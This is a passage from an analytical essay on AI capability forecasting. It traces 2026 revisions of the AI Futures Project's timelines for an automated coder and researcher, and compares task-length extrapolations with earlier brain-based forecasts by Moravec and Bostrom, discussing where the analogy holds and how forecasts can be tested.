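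They have since revised the forecast several times, and the revisions show which assumptions it is sensitive to. The December version put an automated coder three to five years later than their previous model had, mainly because they changed how they modelled AI's contribution to research, which mattered more than any new evidence about AI systems. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had reduced the task length required from three years to one and the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. The shorter requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or six to nine months, which is between a third and a half of the revision. The rest must come from the faster trend and newer data (own calculation). By August the project had added two other ways of setting the requirement, based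 on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI's help alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, such a speedup had a chance of under 4%. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. If effective compute also grows at twice its earlier rate, a thousandfold disagreement about how much compute is required shifts the forecast date by 18 months instead of three years (own calculation).

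### How far the analogy holds

Forecasters today still choose a unit and assume that enough of it will produce the capability they are forecasting. Bostrom assumed that simulating every neuron would be enough for human-level AI, and Kokotajlo assumes that completing year-long coding tasks will be enough to replace programmers. Nobody has proved either assumption. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the result, but programmers also have to decide what to build and notice when the original plan was wrong. The AI Futures Project's forecasters acknowledge that benchmarks are only a proxy for real-world work. They also expect AI eventually to outperform people at tasks of every length, so the length of task AI can complete should at some point rise faster than any steady exponential. The forecast date can depend as much on when that happens as on the task length a forecaster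 requires.

Agreement between methods can also mislead when they share a source, as it did when Moravec and Merkle both started from the retina. Lifland and colleagues compare several simple extrapolations, which date the automated researcher to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One uses workers' own reports of how much AI helps them, another uses Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it has automated, and METR's estimate of the recent speedup also concerns Anthropic. If progress at Anthropic is unusual, or if its staff overestimate AI's help, several of these dates are wrong for the same reason.

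The early forecasts look better in hindsight partly because later writers choose which trend in hardware progress to apply to them. Erdil and colleagues call Moravec's estimate for computer vision remarkably accurate, because Moore's law would close his 1.6-million-fold gap in about 40 years, by 2016. That pace works out to 6.4 years per factor of ten, but Moravec hoped for the hardware within ten years, so his estimate of the gap held up even though his trend did not. The AI Futures Project repeats the misreading that in 1988 he predicted artificial general intelligence for 2010, but it still considers the record of brain-based forecasts surprisingly good.

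The analogy is weakest on testing, because a forecast of task lengths can be checked against the systems that companies release every few months, whereas faster computers never provided a test of the early brain estimates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario *AI 2027* less than a year after publishing it and found that the quantities it covered were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July. By November, METR's estimate of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario.

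These results show how quickly AI is approaching year-long tasks, but they test less directly whether doing such tasks is enough to replace programmers. That will become clear only when a company has an AI that can do them and decides whether it still needs its programmers. Before then, if the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling while programmers' output hardly rises, the year-long requirement is probably too low. Moravec had no comparable way to check whether he had assigned the brain too few instructions per second.
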